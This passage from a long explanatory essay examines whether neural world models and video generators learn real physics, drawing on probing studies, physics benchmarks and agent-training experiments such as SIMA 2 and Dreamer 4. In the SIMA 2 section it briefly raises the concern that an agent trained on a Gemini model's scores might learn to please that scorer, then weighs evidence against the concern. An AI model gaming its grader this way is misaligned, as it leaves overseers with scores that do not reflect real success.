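Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. When the team gave a very simple method the true state and the same examples, the search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions all five times, so the omission wasn't due to a lack of examples.

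Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it made up a different law for each sample. But the network's force predictions may just have been noisy. Symbolic regression has to return some formula, so it would fit a different meaningless one to each noisy sample. Either way, the force predictions didn't follow Newton's law, and this didn't show in the network's near-perfect predictions of positions.

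They also ran a small trial with three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's full path and the force at 10 of 450 points, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models could presumably recite Newton's law but didn't apply it, which is the opposite of the ball player's problem. Current models are much stronger, so these results may not apply to them.

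### Why the network may have missed the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network treated each bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, it had no information about which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly from the data. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the true coordinates off the network's internal codes for the bins, they got an R² of 0.86. Without precise positions, a network can't work out the distances it needs to work out gravity.

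To repair the network, they gave it the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. The repaired network predicted orbits well, but it used Kepler's method, fitting an ellipse to all the positions so far and continuing the curve.

To get Newton's method, they also had to shorten its memory. In Newton's mechanics, a short time step Δt gives

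next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

so the last two positions are enough, provided that the network can work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network with a long history can avoid that work by fitting a curve. When Liu and colleagues restricted the network to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the force.

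This makes the original failure look less like a limit on what networks can learn from prediction. But Liu and colleagues knew Newton's mechanics and chose a memory length to suit it. Nobody can choose one that way for a kitchen, where the right amount of history depends on whether a robot is pushing a cup or looking for one it put away. The result also suggests a trade-off for Genie. A long memory helps it keep a group of trees in place, but in the orbit experiment a long memory let the network predict orbits without learning the law. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in large video models.

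In physics, an observer effect occurs when a measurement disturbs what it measures. *The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) applies the idea to tests of this kind. Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, so a network might represent some physics before the test and lose it during the test. This worry is reasonable, but it is less troubling because Vafa and colleagues found that other methods of learning from the same examples did well where the fine-tuned network did badly.

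### The Othello experiments

Researchers had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion with Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flipping each other's discs. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

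Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. As a network processes its input, it computes large arrays of numbers called *activations*. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate model, to read the state of each square from these numbers, and it was usually right. When they edited the activations to flip a disc, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The edit is the more important result because it shows that the network was using the information. By the second account of understanding, this network did represent what made its moves legal.

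Also in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe works if it looks for "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. A probe can therefore miss information if the researcher expected it in a different form.

Vafa and colleagues applied their own method to Othello. They gave their transformer random yes-or-no labels for different boards, let it learn from 100 examples, and checked whether it treated two lists of moves alike when they led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70. An untrained copy scored 0.71, so learning to play had not helped. The trained transformer scored 0.62 at telling different boards apart, while the untrained copy scored 0.84.

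They found a partial explanation. The network was more likely to confuse two different boards that allowed exactly the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the full board, it often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the board it drew were still right. It had recovered just enough of the board to predict legal moves, which is what it was originally trained to do. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis that Vafa and colleagues cite, likewise describes a collection of rules of thumb rather than one coherent model of the game.

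Another of their results is more favourable to the network. They trained it on three new tasks that depend on the board, such as identifying which colour has more discs. Prior training on Othello raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% on that task, from 86% to 97% on the second, and from 97% to over 99% on the third. So the trained network contained a good deal of reusable information about the board, though not in a form that guided its first guesses from a few examples.

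The two sets of findings are compatible, because a network can represent the board well enough to find legal moves and still not rely on the board when it learns something else. Similarly, a video generator might infer only as much about a scene as it needs to draw the next frame. A hollow melon and a solid one look the same until they land, so a generator could draw the whole fall correctly without representing whether the melon was hollow.

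### Physical quantities inside video models

Othello has a small board and exact rules. To find out whether video generators represent anything comparable, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, looked for physical quantities inside three publicly available models, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. All three are *diffusion* models, which generate a video by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The experiment had four steps:

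1. A physics simulator produced 200 videos each of a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball thrown through the air. The simulator supplied the exact speed, direction, momentum and strength of gravity.
2. The team compressed each video into the form the model works with, added noise, and had the model take one step towards removing it, while they recorded the activations.
3. They trained a simple probe to read each quantity from the activations, and tested it on videos it had not seen.
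4. They trained a similar probe on the model's input, to find out what was readable before the model had done anything.

Gravity doesn't show in any single frame, because it is a rate of change of speed. A probe recovered almost nothing about it from one time slice of the noise-free compressed video (R² of 0.07 to 0.12), but did much better from the model's activations for the same slice (R² of 0.41 to 0.81). The model had therefore combined information from different moments. It also stored the result near the object, since a probe recovered gravity more accurately from the 1–2% of activations around the ball than from the average over the whole scene.

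Some of the probes also worked in scenes they were not trained on. The team replaced the ball with a soda can, changed the floor, added more balls and moved the camera. After a simple rescaling based on ten videos, the typical R² was still 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX. It was only 0.30 for Open-Sora, even though Open-Sora's results had been similar to the others' on most quantities in the original scenes when there was little noise.

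Finally, they changed the activations during generation, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello. They took random starts from which the ball would roll left and pushed the activations in the direction the probe associated with rolling right. In all three models, this reversed the ball more often than a text prompt saying it should roll right, which worked 30% of the time for Wan and under 5% for the others. As a control, they also pushed the activations towards the left, which never sent the ball right.

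By the second account, this is decent evidence that the models represent the direction of motion and use it. For speed, momentum and gravity, Kneifl and colleagues showed only that the information is present. They tried to steer other quantities but failed. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) repeats the standard caution that a probe measures what a researcher can decode, not what the model uses. Kneifl and colleagues add that their probes read physical states, such as a ball's speed, and don't reveal whether the model has the laws that connect one state to the next. The scenes were also simple, with rigid objects rather than ones that break when they land, such as a melon.

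The result is also hard to apply to Genie 4 because these three models process a whole clip at once, so when they work on an early frame they already have a noisy version of the later ones. In the collision videos, the activations for moments before the impact contained much information about the ball's speed afterwards. Genie 4 has to draw the melon leaving the plinth before any frame of the landing exists. It may represent gravity too, but it would have to do so from the past alone. Because Google hasn't released the network, nobody outside the company can run the same test on it.

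### No explicit state, and what errors prove

Wang and colleagues state that most video models "lack explicit state modeling". In control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines, a system's *state* is a short list of variables that summarises everything relevant to its future. For the melon, it might be position, velocity, mass and whether the rind is intact. A model with an explicit state updates this list directly, as a game engine does:

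next state = f(current state, action)

A typical video model has only the past frames to work from.

This is consistent with the probing results. Kneifl and colleagues found information about speed and gravity in models of this type, which compute it while processing the frames, without a component designed for it. A model without an explicit state can therefore still represent such facts, but less durably, because it can recover a fact only while it can still use a frame that shows it. It is unknown whether Genie 4 has an explicit state in addition to its frames.

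It is equally hard to infer a missing representation from a visible error. Popular AI makes this point about the castle tower that changes shape, an error that could have at least three other causes. One part of the network may represent the tower's shape while another part fails to use it. The model also picks each frame at random, favoring likely ones, so an improbable frame with a round tower will occasionally come up. And training rewards resemblance to footage, which can include cartoons and special effects. Kneifl and colleagues note that their models were not trained specifically for correct physics, so a wrong result may reflect the mix of training videos or the instructions the model received.

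Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, directly support the idea that a video model can represent more than it displays. They used two collections of paired videos, in which one video of each pair is physically possible and the other is not. They ran the generator backwards, from the finished video towards noise, to obtain its activations. A probe on the activations of the best of three models could classify single videos as possible or impossible with 81% accuracy. On the compressed video that the model takes as input, the same kind of probe was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Yet these models can generate videos that violate the same physical laws.

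Their result also bears on LeCun's case against generators, because the best figure for a version of V-JEPA 2 was lower, at 71%. But the ranking isn't settled. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo and colleagues compared a similar range of models and, according to Kneifl and colleagues, found V-JEPA the best. Punzo and colleagues also repeated their tests on videos with disturbed timing, since a probe that still succeeds on those is probably detecting appearances rather than physics.

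Errors are evidence against understanding, just as convincing scenes are evidence for it, because a system that represented the melon's mass and used it properly would make fewer of them. The pattern of errors is more informative than their existence. If one melon in fifty falls too slowly for no apparent reason, the model may have the right rule but apply it unreliably. If heavy melons consistently fall faster than light ones, the model has learned a wrong rule, and a robot that trains in its worlds will learn it too.

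## How accurate is the physics in generated video?

Researchers need measurements to tell a wrong rule from an unreliable one, and they have built several benchmarks that test how accurate the physics in generated video is. None of the benchmarks described here includes Genie 4, and most appeared before its release, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

The tested models could be more or less accurate than Genie 4. Genie 4 has to draw each frame in a fraction of a second, while most of them can spend much longer on a clip, but it is also newer than nearly all of them. The benchmarks are best read as a guide to errors common in models trained on video, and Genie 4 probably makes some of the same errors.

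### Comparing a generated clip with a real one

The most widely used test, Physics-IQ, relies on filmed experiments. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) staged 66 scenes for *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, which first circulated in 2025. The scenes cover solid mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism. In one, a chain of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle. Three cameras filmed each scene twice, producing 396 eight-second videos.

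A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those three seconds if it takes a single image as input. Most models also get a description that doesn't reveal the outcome. The model then generates the next five seconds. In the domino scene, the generated part starts when the first domino has tipped but hasn't yet touched the second.

Four measures compare the result with the real footage: where things move, where and when they move, where and how much they move, and how closely the pixels match. The first three use the same kind of ratio:

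overlap = area that moves in both videos / area that moves in either video

Suppose the duck stops a chain of 20 dominoes after the tenth in the real video, but all 20 fall in the generated one. Ten dominoes move in both videos and 20 move in at least one, so the overlap for "where" is about 0.5.

Two real runs of an experiment don't match perfectly, because a domino may skid or a ball may bounce a little differently. Motamed and colleagues therefore scored the second real run against the first and set that result as 100%. The best of the eight model versions they tested scored 29.5%. The models included OpenAI's original Sora, Runway Gen 3 and Google's Lumiere and VideoPoet. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

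The score combines accuracy in place and timing. A generated ball that takes the right path half a second late does well on place and badly on timing. The best model's 29.5% therefore isn't the share of physics it has learned.

### What the 2026 revision corrected

Models lost some marks for reasons unrelated to physics. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark with two of its creators as advisers, found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear descriptions. One description was of a stationary rubber duck on a table, and a model added a hand that reached in and touched it. This is physically possible, but it doesn't match the footage.

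Another description said that a tennis ball rolled out of a pipe towards a duck, but not how fast, and in one model's video the ball stopped short. The new description says that the ball hits the duck, which removes the ambiguity but also gives the model part of the answer.

In 59 of the videos, the measures had also picked up movement that wasn't part of the experiment, such as the turning of the apparatus. Rädsch and colleagues masked this movement. They also changed the scoring so that every experiment counts equally and has its own ceiling, based on its two takes.

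They then ran six models through both versions. Clearer descriptions raised every model's score except Wan 2.2's, and removing the stray movement lowered all six scores. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. The original ranking had therefore partly measured how well models handled vague instructions. Rädsch and colleagues also found that OpenAI's Sora 2 did notably worse in April 2026 than in October 2025, so a score for a model that runs on a company's servers can go out of date without any announcement.

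The paper *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) quotes the revised leaderboard as it stood on 23 September 2026. These are some of the scores for models that start from a single image:

| Model | Physics-IQ Verified score |
|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super (Nvidia, 64 billion parameters) | 42.7 |
| MiniMax H3 | 39.8 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano (Nvidia, 16 billion parameters) | 37.3 |
| Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | 34.8 |
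| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (Tencent) | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 (14 billion parameters) | 32.2 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 26.5 |

The best scores before and after the revision, 29.5 and 42.7, are not comparable because the revision changed the scale. Models that take in the opening video rather than one frame do better, and the highest published score among them is Magi-1's 48.4. Genie 4 is closer to these models because it works from its own earlier frames.

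### Recovering gravity, friction and viscosity

An overlap score can detect an error without identifying its cause. If a generated ball lands in the wrong place, the model may have gotten gravity, friction or the bounce wrong. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, first released in January 2026) tries to isolate one physical concept at a time.

One half of WorldBench covers everyday expectations, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a pillar comes out the other side. The other half recovers physical constants. The team filmed objects falling or flying through the air, steel balls sinking through glycerine, corn syrup and honey, and a steel block sliding down ramps covered in different materials. A model continued each video, and software tracked the object to find its acceleration or its final speed. For the ramp, the friction coefficient follows from

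friction = (g sin θ − a) / (g cos θ)

where θ is the angle of the ramp, a is the block's acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. On the real recordings of falling objects, the method gave gravity as 9.78 metres per second squared, very close to the true 9.81. Errors in the generated videos therefore come mostly from the models and not from the measuring.

The team also made simulated versions of the gravity tests, with these results:

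| Model | Gravity in a straight drop | Gravity in a throw |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Cosmos 2.5 (Nvidia) | 10.5 ± 3.9 | 12.5 ± 3.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | 5.8 ± 2.6 | 4.6 ± 3.7 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 2.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | 1.2 ± 2.6 | 0.1 ± 1.0 |
| CogVideoX | −0.2 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 1.6 |

A negative value means that objects accelerated upwards on average. The comparison favours Cosmos, which received the start of each video. The other four received a single image, and a still picture of a falling object doesn't show how fast it is falling.

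The spread of the results matters as much as the average. On the real drops, the smaller version of Cosmos 2 averaged 8.9 m/s², fairly close to the correct 9.8, but with a spread of 4.8 either way. A melon would take 0.70 seconds to fall one metre at the low end of that range and 0.38 seconds at the high end, compared with the correct time of 0.45 seconds. Upadhyay and colleagues found such variation even between repeated runs with the same object and path.

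The models did better on friction than on viscosity. Most reliably gave rubber more friction than plastic, but in most comparisons between liquids they were close to chance at picking the thicker one. Upadhyay and colleagues think the models rely on what is common in their training footage, because unusual materials such as honey looked too much like average ones. Similarly, the models did well with a ball rolling down a ramp but had more trouble when the ball hit a block at the bottom.

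### Forty tests that need no real footage

Filming and calibrating experiments is slow, and most tests so far are about moving objects. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) avoids both limits by testing ratios. Ignoring air resistance, a ball thrown at 45 degrees that lands at its starting height should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels. This ratio is the same for any speed and any strength of gravity, and a tester can measure both distances in pixels without knowing the scale of the scene.

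The 40 tests include light reflecting from a mirror, pendulums of different lengths, magnets falling near metal, melting ice and droplets merging. Gao and colleagues generated four videos for each test with each of eight models, 1,280 in all. A clip can earn up to 15 points out of 100 for keeping the scene coherent and measurable. The other 85 are for physics, and a clip that isn't coherent enough gets none of them. Most physics marks fall gradually as the error grows. In one pendulum test, for instance, a 20% error on one measure still earns half the marks for that measure.

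ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 scored highest, at 57.8, followed by MiniMax H3 at 54.9 and Cosmos 3 Super at 42.5. CogVideoX scored lowest, at 18.8. Gao and colleagues ran the same physics measurements on animations built to obey the laws of physics. These averaged 97.5, so a perfect generator would score close to full marks.

Scores vary widely between tests. All eight models scored above 93 on connected vessels, in which the liquid should settle at the same level in each, but the average for free fall was 27. Every free-fall clip was coherent enough to measure, so the low scores reflect how the objects fell. Gao and colleagues suggest that the models may do better on some tests partly because those tests involve fairly stable arrangements.

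Two tests with melting ice show how a model might get the right result for the wrong reason. When floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. If the ice contains a stone, the level should drop, because the stone displaces less water once it has sunk. Seedance scored 95.6 on the first test and 15.0 on the second, with no marks for physics. A model that always kept the water level the same would produce that pattern. With four clips per test, this is only a suspicion, but it is a good reason to test in pairs, with one case where the obvious answer is right and one where it is wrong.

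Ratio tests would suit Genie 4 well, because a subscriber can't measure absolute distances in a generated scene. An object dropped from rest should fall a quarter of the total distance in the first half of the time, whatever the strength of gravity. Anyone could check this by counting frames.

### Asking for a different gravity

A model that always generated Earth's gravity would do well on a drop test, but it would be a poor simulator when a user asked for the Moon. In September, *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tested for this by changing one requested value at a time and keeping the rest of the scene fixed. It then measured the slope, which is how much the value in the video changes when the requested value changes by one unit. A faithful model has a slope of 1, and a model that ignores the request has a slope of 0.

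For a ball in flight, the slopes were −0.02 for LTX-Video, 0.07 for CogVideoX and −0.03 for DynamiCrafter. Correct videos from a simulator had a slope of 1.0001, pooled over all the tests.

The gravity in CogVideoX's videos depended on the *seed*, the number that fixes the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. With one seed, gravity was about 11.4 whether the prompt called for 5 or 15. With another, it was about 7.1 throughout. Within each seed, the motion was smooth and consistent. Averaging the two seeds gives 9.3, which would suggest that the model had roughly learned Earth's gravity, although neither seed produced that value. If Genie 4 behaved the same way, gravity might differ from one visit to the next.

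Khanbayov and Kurban used three older models and very plain drawn scenes, unlike most training footage. In ten of the eighteen combinations of model and physical quantity, no clip was clean enough to measure. They also concede that only the result for LTX-Video's ball is strong enough to show that the request had no effect, and that the other results don't show an effect but can't rule one out.

Newer models did little better in a larger study. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models on 100 scenes in which several objects interact. To estimate the gravity in a generated clip, the researchers re-ran the scene in a physics simulator with many different values and picked the one whose motion matched best. Even for the best model, MiniMax H3, the typical error in gravity was 74%, compared with 3.6% when they applied the same procedure to videos with correct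 physics. When prompted for the Moon's gravity of 1.62 m/s², MiniMax H3 generated motion that matched 11.8 m/s².

Li and colleagues also tested pairs of scenes on either side of a tipping point. In one pair, a fast book knocks a can onto a shelf, and a slower one leaves it on the table. MiniMax H3 got the outcome right in 67% to 70% of single clips near the tipping point, but got both scenes in a pair right only 19% to 23% of the time. Tossing a coin for each clip would get both right about 25% of the time, so the model often seems to generate the same outcome in both scenes. Wan 2.2 had the best result on pairs, 42%, when prompts described the expected outcome. Without those descriptions, no model exceeded 12%.

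### Do the models copy the nearest example?

Kang and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation for such failures in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, before most of these tests existed. They trained video generators on a simulated two-dimensional world of moving and colliding objects. Because they had made the training videos, they knew exactly which test cases were new to the models.

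The generated motion was nearly perfect when conditions resembled those in training, but the generators failed outside the training range, where they seemed to imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general law. If so, a generator that had seen balls only up to a certain speed would slow a faster ball to a familiar speed. Near-perfect results on familiar cases are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The planetary network similarly predicted orbits without using Newton's law.

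Later work with larger models, trained on real footage, gives stronger evidence of the failure than of the proposed explanation, that models fall back on familiar cases. In WorldBench, honey behaved like an average liquid, which fits that explanation. Khanbayov and Kurban tested it directly, along with a rival explanation that a model always drifts towards a single default, such as Earth's gravity. They had enough data to compare the two in eight combinations of model and physical quantity, and neither explanation fitted any of them. In five of the eight, the seed clearly determined the value.

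These results are compatible with the findings of Kang and colleagues, whose generators learned from a small and fully controlled set of videos. A model trained on a huge mixture of films, cartoons and slow-motion clips may have many "nearest examples" for a falling ball, and the seed may select one. This is speculation, but it would explain why each clip is consistent even though the clips differ so much from one another.

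### Realism and accuracy

Visual realism is not a reliable sign of accurate physics in generated video. Motamed and colleagues found no relation between a model's visual realism and its physics score. In *Principia* (2026), a benchmark of more than 500 real scenes covering eight principles of mechanics, none of the six video generators scored above 0.42 on physics, although they scored around 0.8 on standard visual tests.

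Some visual measures give good scores to videos in which almost nothing moves. Li and colleagues included a dummy entry that repeated the first frame throughout the clip. It beat all ten models on standard measures of similarity to the correct video, because most of the picture doesn't change when a can falls over. Among the real models, PhysRVG came closest to the correct video pixel by pixel, but its objects moved about 1% as far as they should have, and it had the largest error in gravity.

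However, when Upadhyay and colleagues asked 50 people to rate generated videos, the ratings rose with the overlap between the generated objects and the correct ones. The correlation was 0.77 for realism and 0.85 for quality of motion, where 1 is perfect. Both sets of findings can be true if people notice an object in the wrong place but not one that falls at two-thirds of the right speed. Large physical errors would then make a video look worse, but its appearance would be a poor guide to subtler ones.

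Using an AI model as the judge is cheap and common, but it doesn't solve the problem. Khanbayov and Kurban had a small vision-language model, which takes pictures and text, rate 630 clips from 1 to 5. Its ratings had almost no relation to how well the motion fitted a physical law. It gave a 5 to a clip that had collapsed into visual noise and a 1 to a clip of a clean fall.

Stronger judges do better but still have trouble with physics. Gao and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88% of questions about the objects in videos but only 65% of questions about their physical behaviour. *QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that when such models estimate physical quantities, they often rely more on remembered facts than on the video. A judge that does this might report that a melon fell normally, even if it didn't, because it relied on how melons usually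 fall.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. Gao and colleagues compared their measurements with people's rankings of pairs of clips from the same test. The measurements agreed with a person 52% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with a person 43% of the time, but two people agreed with each other only 57% of the time. These results matter for Genie 4 because Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same kind of model as the AI judge, checks its frames to see whether each step of a request has happened. That is an easier job than measuring gravity.

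### What larger models and special training achieve

The simplest way to reduce physics errors may be to make the models bigger. On Physics-IQ Verified, the 64-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 scores 5.4 points higher than the 16-billion version, and the 14-billion version of Wan 2.2 scores 4.5 points higher than a 5-billion version.

In other tests, larger models did no better. In WorldBench's simulated tests of everyday expectations, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 2 averaged 0.27 on overlap, compared with 0.32 for the 2-billion version, and it also scored lower on real footage. *Principia* likewise reports that larger networks were no more physically consistent. Models of different sizes can also differ in training, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. If every fourfold increase in size added 5.4 points, Cosmos 3 would need to be more than two million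 times larger to reach 100. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the calculation suggests that increasing size alone is an unpromising way to make the physics accurate.

Training on physics looks more promising. Li and colleagues made 72,000 simulated videos with known gravity, friction and speed, and further trained the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 on them. They also added a component that encodes the requested numbers separately from the surrounding words. The error in gravity fell from 95% to 69%. In the version that did best overall, the error in speed fell from 86% to 46%.

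The model also improved on four kinds of interaction it had not practised, where its error in speed fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. This counts against the idea that video models can only copy. But these interactions used familiar objects and ranges of gravity and speed, so they don't test the situation in which Kang and colleagues' generators failed.

*World Models Need a Physical Registry* proposes changing the generator itself. An ordinary video model mixes information about how a scene looks with information about how it will change. The proposal gives the second kind its own place, in four steps:

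1. A frozen V-JEPA-type network looks at the first frame and predicts an abstract description of the next few seconds.
2. The generator stores this forecast in a set of extra slots, the "registry", next to the data for the video.
3. While the generator removes noise from the video, the slots and the video data influence each other.
4. In training, the system also adjusts the slots to match a description of what really happened next.

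This combines the two sides of LeCun's argument, since a network that predicts without drawing guides one that draws.

The headline gain was 9.9 points on Physics-IQ Verified over ordinary fine-tuning, but the models in that experiment trained on the benchmark's own centre-camera videos and were tested on side views of the same scenes. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of designs but a poor measure of new physical knowledge. When the training data was separate from the benchmark, models that start from one image gained between 1.5 and 6.3 points. The registry added less than half a percent to the size of the 16-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3, yet the improved model scored 43.6, level with the 64-billion-parameter version's 42.7 given the variation between runs. This is good evidence that design can make up for a large difference in size.

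Other researchers supply the physics from outside the model. *PhysRAG* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of 170 real videos of phenomena such as collisions and combustion, and gives the generator the most relevant one as an example. The paper reports better physics, though GPT-4o scores the results on one of its two benchmarks. *Agentic Physics-Grounded Video Generation via Memory-Augmented In-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that generates a full clip, checks it for physical errors and repairs only the faulty parts. The paper reports consistent improvements on Physics-IQ Verified.

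### The errors that remain

The errors are now smaller but still large. The error in gravity fell from 95% to 69%, compared with 3.6% for the correct videos. Training that reduces these errors may not make the right events happen, and vice versa. One of Li and colleagues' two trained versions got worse on three of the ten measures of whether the right events happened. In their tests of the original ten models, 929 of 2,385 gravity measurements had a large error even though the right event occurred, and 48 had a small error but the wrong event occurred.

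Earlier attempts to improve models' physics through training also had mixed results. Another team's PhysRVG, a version of Wan 2.2 trained for this purpose, made smaller errors in friction than the original but larger ones in gravity and speed.

Some of the remedies also take more time than a real-time generator has. The registry makes it possible to start ten versions of a clip from different noise seeds, compare them partway through, and finish only the most promising one. This added between 2 and 5 points for most models, which makes sense if the seed largely determines the physics. But Genie 4 would have to choose before showing the next frame. Repairing a finished clip is even harder, because by then the user has seen the melon fall and may have interacted with it.

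## Do agents trained or tested in generated worlds do better in the real one?

A generated world with bad physics may still be useful to a robot. Its usefulness depends on whether an agent that practises there does better in the real world, and whether a test there predicts how the agent will do in the real world. Researchers can answer both questions by running agents in both settings and counting the successes, so this is the part of Google's claim that experiments can settle.

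### Training and testing make different demands

Engineers can measure the sim-to-real gap as a simple difference:

gap = success rate in simulation − success rate in reality

If a robot puts away 90 of 100 cups in a generated kitchen and 60 of 100 in a real one, the gap is 30 percentage points. One possible cause is that the real kitchen is darker. Engineers who build simulators by hand often vary friction, weight and lighting at random during training, so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions, which they hope includes the real ones. A generator whose gravity changes with the random seed also provides variety, but nobody has chosen the range, and it may not include Earth's gravity.

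Practice can still help even when the gap is large. If the same robot would have put away only 40 real cups without the practice, then the practice raised its score by 20 points. To find out, researchers need to compare it with a robot trained with the same effort in some other way.

A simulator doesn't have to be as accurate for testing as it does for training. Suppose three versions of a policy succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time in reality, but 50%, 30% and 10% of the time in a simulator. Every figure is 30 points too low, but the ranking is right, so an engineer can still use the simulator to choose the best version. It would mislead only an engineer who needed the actual success rate, for instance to decide whether the robot was ready for a factory.

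### SIMA 2's practice in Genie 3

Google has published an early result on training agents with Genie 3. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) further trained a small Gemini model, mostly on recordings of people playing video games. The agent sees only the screen and acts through a keyboard and mouse.

The team first put SIMA 2 into photorealistic streets and landscapes from Genie 3 without any training there. It could walk to particular places in many of them, though the team judged this by looking at examples and gave no success rate. They then let it practise:

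1. SIMA 2 receives a task, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store.
2. It attempts the task, and Genie 3 generates the result of each key press.
3. A separate Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the process starts again.

SIMA 2 practised only in urban scenes. Its scores rose on nearly all of the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. The gains in natural landscapes matter more because the agent can't have got them by memorising streets.

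This is evidence that an agent can learn something general in generated worlds. But Genie 3 generated both the streets and the landscapes, so the experiment measured transfer from one generated world to another, with no physical robot involved. Most of the tasks were also navigation, which requires places like the candy store to stay where they are but hardly depends on accurate physics, such as friction. The experiment also had no comparison agent that spent the same effort in ordinary video games, so it can't show that generated worlds were better for training.

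Another concern is that a Gemini model both supplied the scores for training and graded the results, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly. A related experiment makes this less worrying. The SIMA Team used the same method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. At first it succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and after several rounds it succeeded on all of them, again by the Gemini model's scores. But in a further test, people directed an agent that had practised this way through the stages of the game, and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2. ASKA is an ordinary game whose own rules determine whether a shelter has been built, so an agent can't succeed just by appearing to build one.

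The same paper contains a better argument for virtual practice in general. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the team's ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded on 7.0%. So in 2025, knowing a great deal from text and pictures didn't enable a model to act in a three-dimensional world.

That argument has since become weaker. In October 2026, Rao showed Gemini 4 Argon using a real robot arm to stand a fallen mug upright and put a napkin in it, without training for the task. Engineers helped by giving Argon ready-made commands such as "grasp" and "place" and drawing a grid of coordinates over the camera image.

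Training to act also somewhat reduced SIMA 2's reasoning ability. It scored about 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics test, 20% lower on a science test and 8% lower on a coding test. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, which is fair, since similar training has destroyed some models' ability to hold a conversation. SIMA 2 kept most of the reasoning that Gemini had already learned elsewhere, and the losses came from training in games, not in Genie's worlds. Still, they are a reason to doubt the suggestion on Google's Genie 3 page that exploring generated worlds will produce agents capable of reasoning.

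### Learning to find diamonds without playing the game

The agent Dreamer 4 provides a cleaner test because it practised inside a learned model and then had to perform outside it. Its task was to mine a diamond in Minecraft, which requires making a series of better and better tools and takes experienced players about 20 minutes.

An earlier version had already found diamonds by playing the game itself. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported that every agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps. At the game's normal 20 steps a second, that is about 58 days of continuous play. A robot that needed that much trial and error would break many of the objects it handled.

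Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the need to play. Roughly, the method works like this:

1. A network learns from recorded gameplay to predict the next frames from the past frames and the player's actions.
2. The agent practises inside that network. It chooses an action, the network predicts what happens, and the agent chooses again.
3. The system estimates how well each imagined attempt went, and adjusts the policy to make successful actions more likely.
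4. The agent then plays the actual game for the first time.

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. It also did better than agents that simply imitated recorded play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap conclude that imagined practice made the policy more robust and more efficient.

This supports Google's argument by showing, on a small scale, that skills can carry over from a learned model to the world it models. The model's predictions only had to be accurate enough for the agent to learn which actions lead to a diamond.

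The demonstration took place under conditions that favour learned models. Minecraft is a world of blocks with fixed rules, so it is much easier to predict than a kitchen. The model had also learned from footage of the same game in which the agent would be tested. This is more like a robot practising in a model of its own factory than in a kitchen Genie 4 generates from a sentence. Obtaining diamonds for the first time shows that the skill can transfer, but not that it does so reliably.

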